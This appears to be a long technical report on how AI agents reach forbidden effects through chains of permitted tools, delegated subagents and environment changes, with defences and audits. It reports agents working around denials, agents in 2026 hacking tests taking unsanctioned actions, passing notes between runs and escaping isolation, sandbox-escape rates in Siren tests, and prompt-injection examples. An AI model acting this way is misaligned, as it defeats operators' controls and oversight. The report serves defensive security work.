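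This kind of leak is only a small part of the problem for most operators. A monitor with enough information about a single run can detect whether a draft became public during it. The leak may also be rare. In 80 paired scheduling tests, Pandey and colleagues found no dependence on the hidden reason in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis reported a leak only because its program counted a word instead of comparing the offered slots. An effect-scoped rule can go wrong in the same way if its author defines the effect loosely.

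### Binding a denial to the effect

Agents sometimes complete a denied action through another permitted tool, as Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Denial to Detour*. They propose a stricter requirement called effect-level denial. Once the host denies an effect, no later call in the session may cause it, whichever tool the call uses.

A host could meet this requirement by refusing almost everything after a denial, but that would also stop agents from recovering when a tool breaks. The researchers therefore tested each defence in two conditions that differed only in why the call failed. In one, the host denied the call under its policy. In the other, the tool had a technical fault, so switching to another tool was the right response. They used four models and 43 scenarios, 24 of which they rated high-risk because the denied action would, for example, expose sensitive data or disable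 a security control.

Two of the defences deal with recovery advice, the part of an error message that tells an agent how to continue. This advice is useful after a fault but inappropriate after a denial. The memory defence records each denied effect and refuses later calls that would cause it.

| Defence | High-risk denials bypassed | Recovery from ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
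| Remove recovery advice from all failures | 18% | 34% |
| Remove recovery advice from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Instruct the model not to work around denials | 39% | 71% |
| Have a second model review each call | 7% | 9% |
| Remember denied effects | 0% | 81% |
| Remove advice from denials and remember denied effects | 0% | 82% |

Removing the advice from denials is a very easy improvement, because the host can already distinguish denials from faults. The second model had to infer the difference from the conversation, and it blocked almost as many calls after faults as after denials.

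The zeros should be read with caution, because the memory could hardly fail when the test program contained a formula for recognising the denied effect in each scenario. The experiment does show that remembering denials causes little disruption when the host can recognise the effects, since the memory refused no calls in 516 runs with ordinary faults. Removing the advice also reduced how often the memory had to refuse a later call, from 61% of the denial runs to 15%.

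Lian and colleagues also tested an effect-scoped rule in real software, using OpenAI's agent toolkit and a standard file server. The rule covered every tool that could write to a folder shared with an outside company. Across 60 runs with three models, the protected file never reached the folder. In separate runs with a storage fault and no policy against the transfer, the agents still completed the task in 70% to 100% of attempts. The test was small and covered only one kind of effect, but the protection didn't depend on the models complying.

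### What an effect-scoped rule needs to know

Tool-scoped rules are also the norm outside Claude Code. Lian and colleagues examined 468 rules that deny shell commands in public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. They found that 437 of these rules match the beginning of a command or some other pattern in it. To forbid an effect, an operator therefore has to write a separate rule for each tool that could cause it.

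That translation starts with a list of what each tool can change, including its side effects. The host also has to identify which part of a call specifies the target. A file tool may receive a path, a sharing tool a document number, and a message tool an attachment, even when all three refer to the same customer list. If the agent copies the list under a new name, a rule that matches only the original name will miss the copy. The host can instead label the data and carry the label over to every copy, but this will sometimes block harmless files that contain only a little of the original.

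Facts about the destination matter too. In the test with real software, writing to the shared folder disclosed data only because the outside company collected the folder's contents every night. A note in the folder mentioned this, but the description of a file-writing tool would not. The operator has to supply such facts, as the analyst in the publishing example had to add the nightly job.

For tools that run code, the operator has to rely on the sandbox, whose limits may not match the effect the operator wants to prevent. According to Anthropic's guide to sandboxing, Claude Code's built-in network filter allows or blocks connections based on the name of the requested site and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It can therefore block access to a certain site, but it can't stop code from sending customer records to an approved one.

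Permission rules and the sandbox may also resolve conflicts differently. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, users can't override an administrator's deny rule in Claude Code. In the sandbox, however, a setting that allows reading overrides one that forbids it, so users can widen access. An operator who sets the same restriction in both places should test them together.

The host sometimes can't determine whether a call would cause a denied effect. Refusing every such call would bring back the problem of lost recoveries, so it seems reasonable to refuse only when the harm would be serious, ask a person in intermediate cases and allow the rest. A memory of denials also needs a way to lift the denial of an effect once someone with the right authority approves it. Otherwise, a correct denial early in a session could block work that has since become legitimate.

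Remembering denials helps only after the first denial, and in a composition the host may allow every call. The host therefore has to use the operator's list of forbidden effects and keep whatever history those effects depend on, such as a running total or a record of what each exported file contains.

### Clue questions for chains of permitted tools

The six questions below are this report's own proposal, drawn from the cases in this section. Nobody has yet tested them on a collection of real faults.

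1. Which remaining tools can change the same object, or reach the same destination, as the disabled tool? Compare what the tools can do, since their names and categories may hide the overlap.
2. Can any remaining tool run code? If so, treat it as able to cause every effect that its account, credentials and sandbox allow.
3. Can one tool's output become another tool's input? Look first at tools that export, copy or convert data, and then at tools that can send or share the result.
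4. Does the harm depend on a total? If it does, a limit on each call is not enough, and the host needs to keep count.
5. Can the agent read anything that its output must not depend on? If the task doesn't require that information, remove access to it. Otherwise, plan to compare runs.
6. After a denial, what does the host remember, and what does its message tell the agent to do next? The denial should cover the effect through every tool, and the message should not suggest another way to achieve it.

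## Routes through delegated subagents

In the publishing example, the agent can still get the disabled action done by handing the task to the editor, which has a permission the agent lacks. An ordinary helper can also perform the action if the host gives every new subagent a default set of tools that still includes the publish tool.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

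SYSX also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which let the compiler overwrite the records because it had a licence to write in SYSX.

Hardy couldn't find a line of code that was at fault. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to put it there. It could have rejected the billing file's name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to add each new one to a list of forbidden names. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence.

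Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two sources, and other kinds of authority did not involve files.

Hardy's preferred solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. The *cat* command gets its files in much the same way.

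The editor is in the same position as the compiler. It receives a draft from the agent and publishes it using a permission that came from the operator.

### How Android apps lent out their permissions

The best early measurements of this problem come from phones. Android gives each app its own permissions and lets apps send each other messages, so an app that lacks a permission may be able to act through another app that has it. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held a significant permission and had a background component that any other app could contact.

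By that test, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps. These apps met the conditions for the problem but did not necessarily have a fault. To find actual faults, the researchers built a program that traced paths through an app's code from a public entry point to a protected system call, then tested the paths it found. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five core apps. The settings app, for example, would switch the phone's wireless connections on or off at any app's request. The search covered only the core apps and probably missed some paths, so 15 is a minimum.

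Their defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions whenever it receives a request. If app R sends a message to app D, then D keeps only the permissions that both apps hold:

P′(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

The rule applies along a whole chain of requests, so adding an intermediary doesn't get around it. It stopped every attack the researchers had built, but it also made legitimate cooperation harder. An app that found bars serving a particular beer relied on a separate barcode scanner, so under the rule it would have needed camera permission. An app that tracked the user's music would have needed four more permissions, some of which the music service didn't use. Android also had to start extra copies of some apps, so that a request from an app with fewer permissions wouldn't reduce the permissions of the copy the user was working with. In a sample of 20 apps, 11 either provided services to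 other apps or used them, and might have needed small changes.

Felt and colleagues did not reduce an app's permissions when it received a reply. Otherwise, the beer app would have lost access to the user's location as soon as the scanner returned a barcode. They judged attacks through replies to be uncommon. Exempting replies is riskier for agents, because the main agent's model reads the text of a subagent's reply, which may contain instructions.

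### Rights that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that a delegated right may be narrower than the delegator's own but never wider. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as γ′ ≤ γ, where γ is what the delegator holds and γ′ is what it passes on. The delegator may leave out permissions or add conditions. If every step in a chain obeys the rule, then

γₙ ≤ … ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₀

and the last subagent can't receive more than the first grant contained, however long the chain.

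Signed tokens can enforce this without trusting any of the agents. Suppose a document service has a secret key k and issues the agent a token with the condition c₁, "read only". The agent wants a subagent to check one draft, so it adds c₂, "draft 12 only". The signatures form a chain:

s₀ = HMAC(k, token ID)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The subagent receives the token ID, both conditions and s₂. The service knows k, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with s₂ and check that the request meets both conditions. The subagent can add a third condition by using s₂ as the next key. To remove c₂, it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. But the protection fails if the subagent can read the agent's stored credentials, because the agent still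 has its own token.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, name macaroons and Biscuit as two token formats that support attenuation. They built a broker that issues a narrower token for each delegation and ties it to one subagent. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The difference is so large because the comparison system had no limits. The more useful result is that a subagent's reach depended on its task, not on the size of the system. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles.

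According to *Access Control for Agentic AI*, the token must list the permitted operations themselves for the guarantee to hold in practice, because the service can't determine from a scope's name what the delegator meant to allow. Subagents that share a spending limit must also reserve money before spending it, or two of them could each spend the last $100.

### Merged rights and borrowed instructions

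Attenuation controls what passes along a single delegation chain, but the editor is at the end of two chains. It receives the draft from the agent and the right to publish from the operator. Neither grant expands along its chain, yet together they let the editor make the draft public. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation between agents can branch and merge, so this arrangement isn't unusual. The effect resembles the sharing of rights in the take-grant model, except that the agent never obtains the right to publish.

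The Android rule handles merging by taking the intersection of the two sets of rights, so while the editor worked on the agent's request, it could use only the rights they both held and couldn't publish. In the closure, this adds a precondition to the editor's rule that the requester must be allowed to publish. The agent doesn't meet that precondition, so the route disappears.

Instructions are harder to handle because a token can prove that the agent delegated a task, but not that the agent's user wrote every sentence in it. If a customer's email contains a request and the agent forwards the email to a subagent, the request arrives with a valid token. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system that limits each grant by purpose, type of data, operation, destination and number of further delegations, and blocks transfers to destinations outside the grant. But *DelegateGuard* also proves that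 a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. Such a monitor can't distinguish a message containing a harmless summary from one containing a secret.

### SEAgent's graph of calls and data

A defence can instead follow the path that led to each call. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present SEAgent, a program that draws a graph while agents work. Its nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and its edges record calls, messages, results and retrieved text. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of rules, which refer to these labels:

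| Item | Label | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy of its data | General, personal |
| Tool, agent or database | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

SEAgent's rule against confused deputies blocks any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool with sensitivity above low, regardless of what lies between them. In the paper's example, an unverified web-browsing agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. A check on the lock agent alone would allow the call, but SEAgent blocks it because the request came from the browsing agent.

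No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two standard tests of hostile instructions hidden in data. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. Both tests involved single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for delegation, so the evidence for it is one worked example.

SEAgent blocked only two harmless single-agent tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which the labels marked as unfiltered. Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average in the multi-agent tests. A separate component, which selects the earlier context that agents may see, added more time, raising the average for short tasks from under 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. It also reduced token use by 32% and 39% in two longer multi-agent scenarios. Those scenarios ran without labels or enforced rules, so they don't show how often SEAgent would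 interrupt legitimate delegation.

The standard rules are also based on the assumption that agents exceed their authority only in response to hostile input. SEAgent would treat both the drafting agent and the editor as trusted and let the draft through. An operator could add a rule against any path from the drafting agent to the publish tool, but would first have to know that the path mattered. SEAgent also clears its graph after each round of work, so it would miss the nightly job.

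### What current frameworks pass down

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. Nine of the agents can start subagents, which they limit in quite different ways.

| Agent | Main limit on a subagent |
|---|---|
| Hermes | Tools that the caller also has, minus six blocked ones |
| OpenCode | The caller's deny rules and its rules about outside folders |
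| Codex | The caller's sandbox and execution policy |
| Mistral Vibe | Approved profiles only, currently one for exploring code |
| Gemini CLI | The tool settings in the subagent's definition |
| Claude Code, coordinator mode | A fixed list of 16 tools |

Hermes, OpenCode and Codex derive at least part of the limit from the caller. In Gemini CLI, the limit comes from the subagent's definition, so an operator who restricts the main agent has to check the definitions separately.

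Toolkits for building agents often leave it to developers to limit delegation. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, though they ran only LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol ties each token to one server, which helps against stolen tokens, but it has no rule for narrowing rights when one agent delegates to another.

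Subagents can receive broad access by default, even where settings exist to limit it. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, report that OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, gives subagents every tool except four for managing sessions. They also fault Hermes for not matching tools to a subagent's role. This is consistent with the table, because a subagent that can't have more access than its caller may still have far more than its task requires. They also found that if the main agent receives a correction after a subagent has started, the subagent continues with the old instructions.

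Subagents can also inherit permissive settings from the main agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), some of the main agent's modes, including the one that skips permission checks, override a subagent's own permission mode. A subagent may therefore run with fewer restrictions than the operator configured for it.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies which combinations of users, agents and reviewers could bring about each one in 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but still allows the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode, because the shell and delegation remain available. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell and allows only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its other modes.

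Strict inheritance also passes on any gap in the caller's restrictions. A subagent that inherits a ban on the editing tool, along with the caller's shell, can still edit files through the shell, as its caller can. Chen and colleagues also report that OpenCode's planning agent can delegate to subagents that still have the editing tool. This is hard to reconcile with the inherited deny rules that Barbaste and colleagues describe, unless the two groups examined different versions or those rules leave out restrictions tied to an agent's role.

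### Specialists that need more rights than their callers

Strict inheritance would close the editor route, but it would also stop the editor from publishing anything the agent sends, including drafts that a person has approved. Many specialists exist because they can do something their callers can't. As the beer app's need for camera permission shows, the strict rule leads operators to give callers extra rights so that their helpers will work, which leaves the callers with more authority than before.

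Tighter grants don't always make agents less useful. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a main agent to choose tools and folders for its subagents. The grants became more precise, and the agents completed more tasks. This answers the objection for ordinary helpers, whose callers already have every permission the task needs. Specialists like the editor need a different solution because their callers lack some of those permissions.

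One option is for the editor to accept only a draft's number and a request for review, with no free text. This leaves less room for instructions in the request, although the editor still has to read the draft's text. The restriction resembles Hardy's solution if the number works only for drafts that the requester is entitled to submit.

Requiring approval where an action takes effect is stronger because it doesn't depend on the editor's judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authorisation again at every privileged action and never treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. The publish tool could require a record that a person had approved that exact version of the draft. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this conditional delegation, since the editor holds the right to publish but can use it only when the condition is met. Operators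 have to choose the conditions sparingly, because a person who sees many approval requests may stop reading them. In Gemini's default mode, 473 of the 552 possible outcomes need the user's confirmation.

Separate identities let a service tell an editor working for the agent from the same editor working for human staff. The host could start a new copy of the editor for each requester, as Felt and colleagues did with Android apps, and give each copy its own token. Extra copies were a burden on a phone in 2011, but agent hosts already start subagents in fresh conversations. Separate identities are not enough on their own, however, because the operating system can still apply the wrong authority to a program with a clear identity, as happened with Tymshare's compiler.

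A sensible default is for general-purpose subagents to inherit all of their callers' restrictions, while the operator lists the few specialists that may do things their callers may not. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests adding meta-permissions, which determine what permissions an agent may grant to others. For each listed specialist, the check belongs in the tool that causes the effect, with the narrow interface as a second layer.

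### Clue questions for delegation

These six questions are this reference's own proposal, and no one has yet tried them on a set of real deployments.

1. Can the agent start or message anything that holds a right the operator took away from it? Include subagents and services that other teams configured.
2. What does a new subagent receive when nobody specifies its tools? Check the running host for deny rules, sandbox limits and permission modes separately, since it may pass down some and not others.
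3. When a subagent uses a right, does the service check the subagent's authority, the requester's or both?
4. Do grants from different delegators meet in one subagent? If so, list the effects that the combined grants allow.
5. Whose words can reach the subagent in a request, or the caller in a reply? Treat text from outsiders as a possible instruction in both directions.
6. If the operator tightens a rule during a task, does the change reach subagents that are already running?

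## Routes through changes to the environment

The editor has to accept a request before it publishes anything, but the notes-folder route requires no such acceptance. The agent makes one permitted change to its environment (the files, settings, stored notes and running programs around it), and the nightly job later uses that change and produces the forbidden effect.

### How a permitted change takes effect later

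The nightly job only copies text, but build tools, editors and schedulers read files that determine what they run next, often outside the agent's sandbox and with all of the user's rights. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises security research in which coding agents stayed inside their sandboxes while trusted programs outside later ran what the agents had written.

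An agent can also change what it is able to do next by editing a stored setting. Suppose the operator has closed the share-link route by letting only colleagues open links. The file service keeps that setting in a workspace file, along with harmless display preferences. The agent is allowed to edit the file because users ask it to change those preferences. If it also changes the link setting, perhaps while tidying up, this permitted edit will let outsiders open links again as soon as the service rereads the file.

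The closure includes this route only if one of its rules derives a permission. Here, the rule is that if the agent can edit the settings file and the service rereads it, outsiders can open share links. An analyst who treats permissions as fixed will leave that rule out.

Shared memory can carry a request from one session into another. Suppose a drafting agent without the publish tool adds an ordinary to-do item to a memory file that several agents share, noting that draft 12 still needs publishing. The next morning, someone on the website staff starts a session that has the publish tool, and the host copies the note into the model's instructions. The model has no other reason to publish the draft, but if it acts on the note, the draft becomes public without approval.

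### Connections outside the tool list

The process that completes one of these routes, like the nightly job, is usually missing from the agent's tool list. It doesn't appear in the host's log either, because the log ends with a permitted write.

Starting from the places the agent can change works better. For each one, the analyst asks which processes read it, which accounts they run under and when they run. Schedules and service configurations contain part of this information. File access records contain more, because they show which programs opened a file, but they cover only the recording period. A week of records has about a 23% chance (7/30) of including a job that runs once a month.

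The list of readers also changes without anyone deciding that it should. Miner points out that coding tools adopt one another's conventions, so more and more files can start a program, "and nobody owns the whole list". If the readers of a shared place are unknown, a cautious analyst can add a node for one unknown reader, with the rights of the most powerful account that can open the place. The operator can remove that node later by finding out what reads the place or by restricting who may read it.

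### Gaps between scheduled events

Some of these edges exist only at certain times. The nightly job connects the folder to the public site for a few minutes a day, and a temporary token may connect an agent to a service for an hour. Routes that use these temporary edges correspond to sneak timing, which helped cause the Mercury-Redstone 1 fault.

The closure includes time-dependent routes because it treats every permission as available at once, but it doesn't distinguish routes that could happen from those that couldn't. For example, if the operator adds a clean-up job that deletes unapproved drafts from the notes folder at 01:00, before the copying job runs at 02:00, the closure still includes the route because it doesn't account for deletions.

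The analyst can check this by drawing a graph in which each node describes the whole situation at one moment and each edge is an event that changes it.

| State | Time | Draft in folder? | Draft public? | Next events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 02:00 to 01:00 | No | No | Agent writes: B. Clean-up runs: C |
| B | 02:00 to 01:00 | Yes | No | Clean-up runs: C |
| C | 01:00 to 02:00 | No | No | Agent writes: D. Copying job runs: A |
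| D | 01:00 to 02:00 | Yes | No | Copying job runs: E |
| E | 02:00 to 01:00 | Yes | Yes | The forbidden effect has happened |

If the agent can write at any hour, the draft can become public through A, C, D and E. If the agent never works between 01:00 and 02:00, it can't get from C to D, and the closure's report was a false alarm. The state graph adds this information about order, which helps in choosing a repair. Running the jobs closer together would shorten the gap. Making the copying job check each file's approval would close it, as long as nobody can alter the file between the check and the copy. Security engineers call this risk a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

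But the table assumes that the clean-up always finishes on time. If a large export delays it past 02:00, state B leads to publication too. The analyst has to include late and missed jobs as events, or the state graph will miss a route that exists. The closure never misses a route for this reason, because it doesn't rely on the clean-up.

The larger problem is the size of the state graph, as it was for the early attack graphs. Twenty yes-or-no conditions and a clock with 24 hourly positions give 24 × 2²⁰ states, or about 25 million, and 40 conditions with the same clock give about 26 trillion. An analyst can keep the graph small by drawing it for one candidate route at a time, with only the conditions on that route and the events that change them. The table needed only the time, the folder and the public site.

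### Three incidents from 2026

In 2026, three organisations described tests of hacking skills in which agents acted on real outside systems. To measure what the models could do, all three had turned off safeguards that models normally have. The important question for a sneak search is whether each connection to the outside systems was visible in the configuration before the test began.

| Incident | Connection | Visible beforehand? |
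|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet access, granted on purpose | Yes |
| OpenAI, between runs | A package service that many runs could change and read | Yes |
| OpenAI, to outside systems | Unknown flaws in software | No |
| Anthropic | Internet access, left open by mistake | Yes, in the settings but not in the prompts |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and none of them broke out of its sandbox.

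A graph search would have found that connection in one step, but AISI already knew about it. The search would have been more useful for listing what the connection allowed, since access intended for downloads also let agents send messages and post files. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The graph would also have needed to cover more than one run. One agent left accounts and files on a public website, along with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did so. A graph of a single run would show the website only as a destination and omit the path through it to later runs.

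OpenAI's case is partly an example of this. In July 2026, agents in the company's own tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May. The company intended most runs to be separate, but many downloaded software packages from the same internal service with the same credential. That credential also allowed writing, so agents could leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. A search that included two runs would have found this route, because one run could write to the service and the other could read from it.

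The later steps relied on unknown software flaws, which a search can't find if it assumes every part works as intended. Such a search could still have singled out the package service, which accepted the agents' requests and had the internet access they lacked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that rebuilding the service in early July erased the notes, but that agents had created a new message board in another form by 8 July. The repair removed the messages and restricted some requests, but separate runs could still change and observe the same service. An effect-scoped rule would have forbidden communication between runs by any means. One internal team had noticed the notes in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not recognise the notes' significance.

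Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A graph based on the prompts would have lacked an edge to the internet, and a search of it would have wrongly shown outside systems to be unreachable. A graph based on the enforced network settings, or on a test connection from inside the environment, would have included the edge. Boeing likewise preferred wire lists to overview drawings because the lists showed the actual connections.

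Anthropic needed two attempts to find all four incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of runs that also had internet access, and so missed the fourth incident. The company believes none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls AISI's case an authority failure, in which an agent misuses access it already has, and OpenAI's a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a control. Sneak searches suit authority failures, but the two kinds of failure can be connected. OpenAI reports that agents that first exploited a flaw to reach the internet relied partly on information from the notes, so removing the visible route might have made the route through the flaw harder to find.

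### Reachability and tendency

All 122 of AISI's runs had internet access, but 112 contained no unsanctioned action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with such actions among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI reports one among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, since later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, but the gap is large. A permission graph would be the same for both models, because it shows whether a route exists and not how often a particular model takes it.

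*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic used to measure directly models' tendency to escape a sandbox. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside it. The test has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, none of which authorises the model to use anything outside, according to a Chinese news summary, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems.

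The same summary gives the rates at which models misused outside resources, meaning that they used them without reasonable authorisation:

| Model | Scenarios in which it misused resources outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Each scenario deliberately includes the weakness and the bait, so its complete graph should contain a route whichever model is running. The fall from 25.8% to 1.6% or less therefore reflects a change in the models rather than in what they could reach.

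The rate also depends on which effect the operator cares about. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the newer models rarely misused what they found but still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. These results may encourage an operator who wants to protect credentials, but they are much less encouraging for one who wants nothing to leave the sandbox.

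Low misuse rates also add up. If an agent had an independent 1.6% chance of misusing something at each such temptation, it would have an even chance of at least one misuse after about 43 of them. Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so ordinary work should present fewer temptations, and Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world probabilities.

A model's tendency to take such routes can change greatly while the graph stays the same. The models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when they were told about it and its limits and asked to stop and report when they lacked access. OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A rate measured in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another.

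The task matters too. In OpenAI's incident, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. AISI found that errors in some of its prompts had led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. Disabling an action can put an agent in the same position if users keep asking for the result of that action. The agent needs an acceptable way to stop and report that it cannot do the task by permitted means.

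Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides deployment risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Measuring an agent's tendencies helps estimate the likelihood, and searching the graph helps estimate the damage. If an agent rarely takes a route, an operator can reasonably close it later than others, but that isn't a good reason to remove it from the graph. AISI reached a similar view after its incident, writing that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

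### Isolated copies, read-only settings and repeated searches

An operator can remove many of these routes by giving each run its own copy of the files it needs. The agent changes the copy, and a person or a checking program decides which changes to bring back. Other processes, such as a nightly job, never read the copy. Deleting the copy after each run also prevents the agent from leaving material in it for the next run.

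The isolation has to include shared services. After its incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the runs took place and required a separate small virtual machine for each workload. However, agents still need to get software packages from somewhere, and an agent that starts with an empty memory has to relearn what it knew the day before. An operator may prefer to keep a shared memory but have someone review notes before a session with more permissions can read them.

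Settings that determine what any program may do should be read-only for the agent. The operating system has to enforce this, not just the host's rules for its file tools. If neither the agent nor anything acting on its output can alter the permission rules, the graph the analyst checked stays accurate until a person changes something. In the share-link example, the operator could move the display preferences into a separate file and lock the file that holds the link setting.

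This is harder with coding agents because their job often includes changing build settings. Miner suggests treating files that can start a program as code, and reviewing them before anyone opens or runs the project. That keeps the agent useful, but the protection depends on the reviewer recognising which files can start a program.

Neither measure removes the need to search again. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". A new scheduled job, a new reader of an old folder or a wider credential can each supply the one precondition a route was missing. The closure is quick to run, so the main work is keeping the facts current. An operator can reduce that work by automatically exporting schedules, network rules and permission files, and repeating the search whenever one of them changes.

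OpenAI recommends going further and having its own AI agents continuously try to break the guarantees of a live system. These tests can find flawed software, which a graph of working parts leaves out, while searching the graph covers combinations that no tester tried. A change of model also calls for a review, even if every permission stays the same. It adds no edges to the graph, but the new model might take a route that earlier models never took.

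### Clue questions for the environment

The six questions proposed below are based on the cases above. There is no record yet of anyone using them to find faults in real deployments.

1. Which processes read each place the agent can change, under which accounts and at what times? If nobody knows, assume a reader with the strongest account that can open it.
2. Can the agent change a file, setting or schedule that affects what it, or any other program, may do later? Include configuration files meant for other products.
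3. What remains after a session ends, and who can observe it? Look at memory files, caches, outside accounts and the names of files and folders, as well as their contents.
4. Is there a gap between a check and the action it protects? Consider what could change during the gap, and what happens if the check runs late or not at all.
5. Does each connection allow more than its purpose requires? Access for downloading may also permit sending, and a credential for reading may also permit writing.
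6. Does the running system match the drawing? Test a connection that should be closed, and repeat the search after any change to jobs, tools, credentials or models.

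## What current permission audits find and miss

Companies already audit what their agents may do, usually to stop attackers or to find overly broad permissions. The table sorts these audits into four kinds.

| Audit | What goes in | What it asks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-time check | The user's task and the agent's next call | Does this task need this call? | Allow, block or ask a person |
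| Offline agent scan | Tool descriptions, or records of past runs | Does anything match a known dangerous pattern? | Warnings, or the history of an incident |
| Identity path analyser | Accounts, roles and access policies | Which accounts can reach this resource? | Accounts and the paths between them |
| Periodic access review | A list of accounts and permissions | Does this account still need this permission? | Keep or revoke |

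A sneak-path search needs facts from most of these inputs. It checks whether any sequence of working parts could cause a forbidden effect, and returns the routes it finds and the cuts that would block them.

### Comparing each call with the user's task

A call-time check decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. SEAgent, for example, examines the path that led to the call. Researchers have built most of these checks to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Their tests therefore measure how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

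*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of rules, each naming a tool and the arguments it may receive. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the emails contains an attacker's request to forward the whole inbox, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

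An attacker's text could also mislead the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver, a program that settles questions of logic. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

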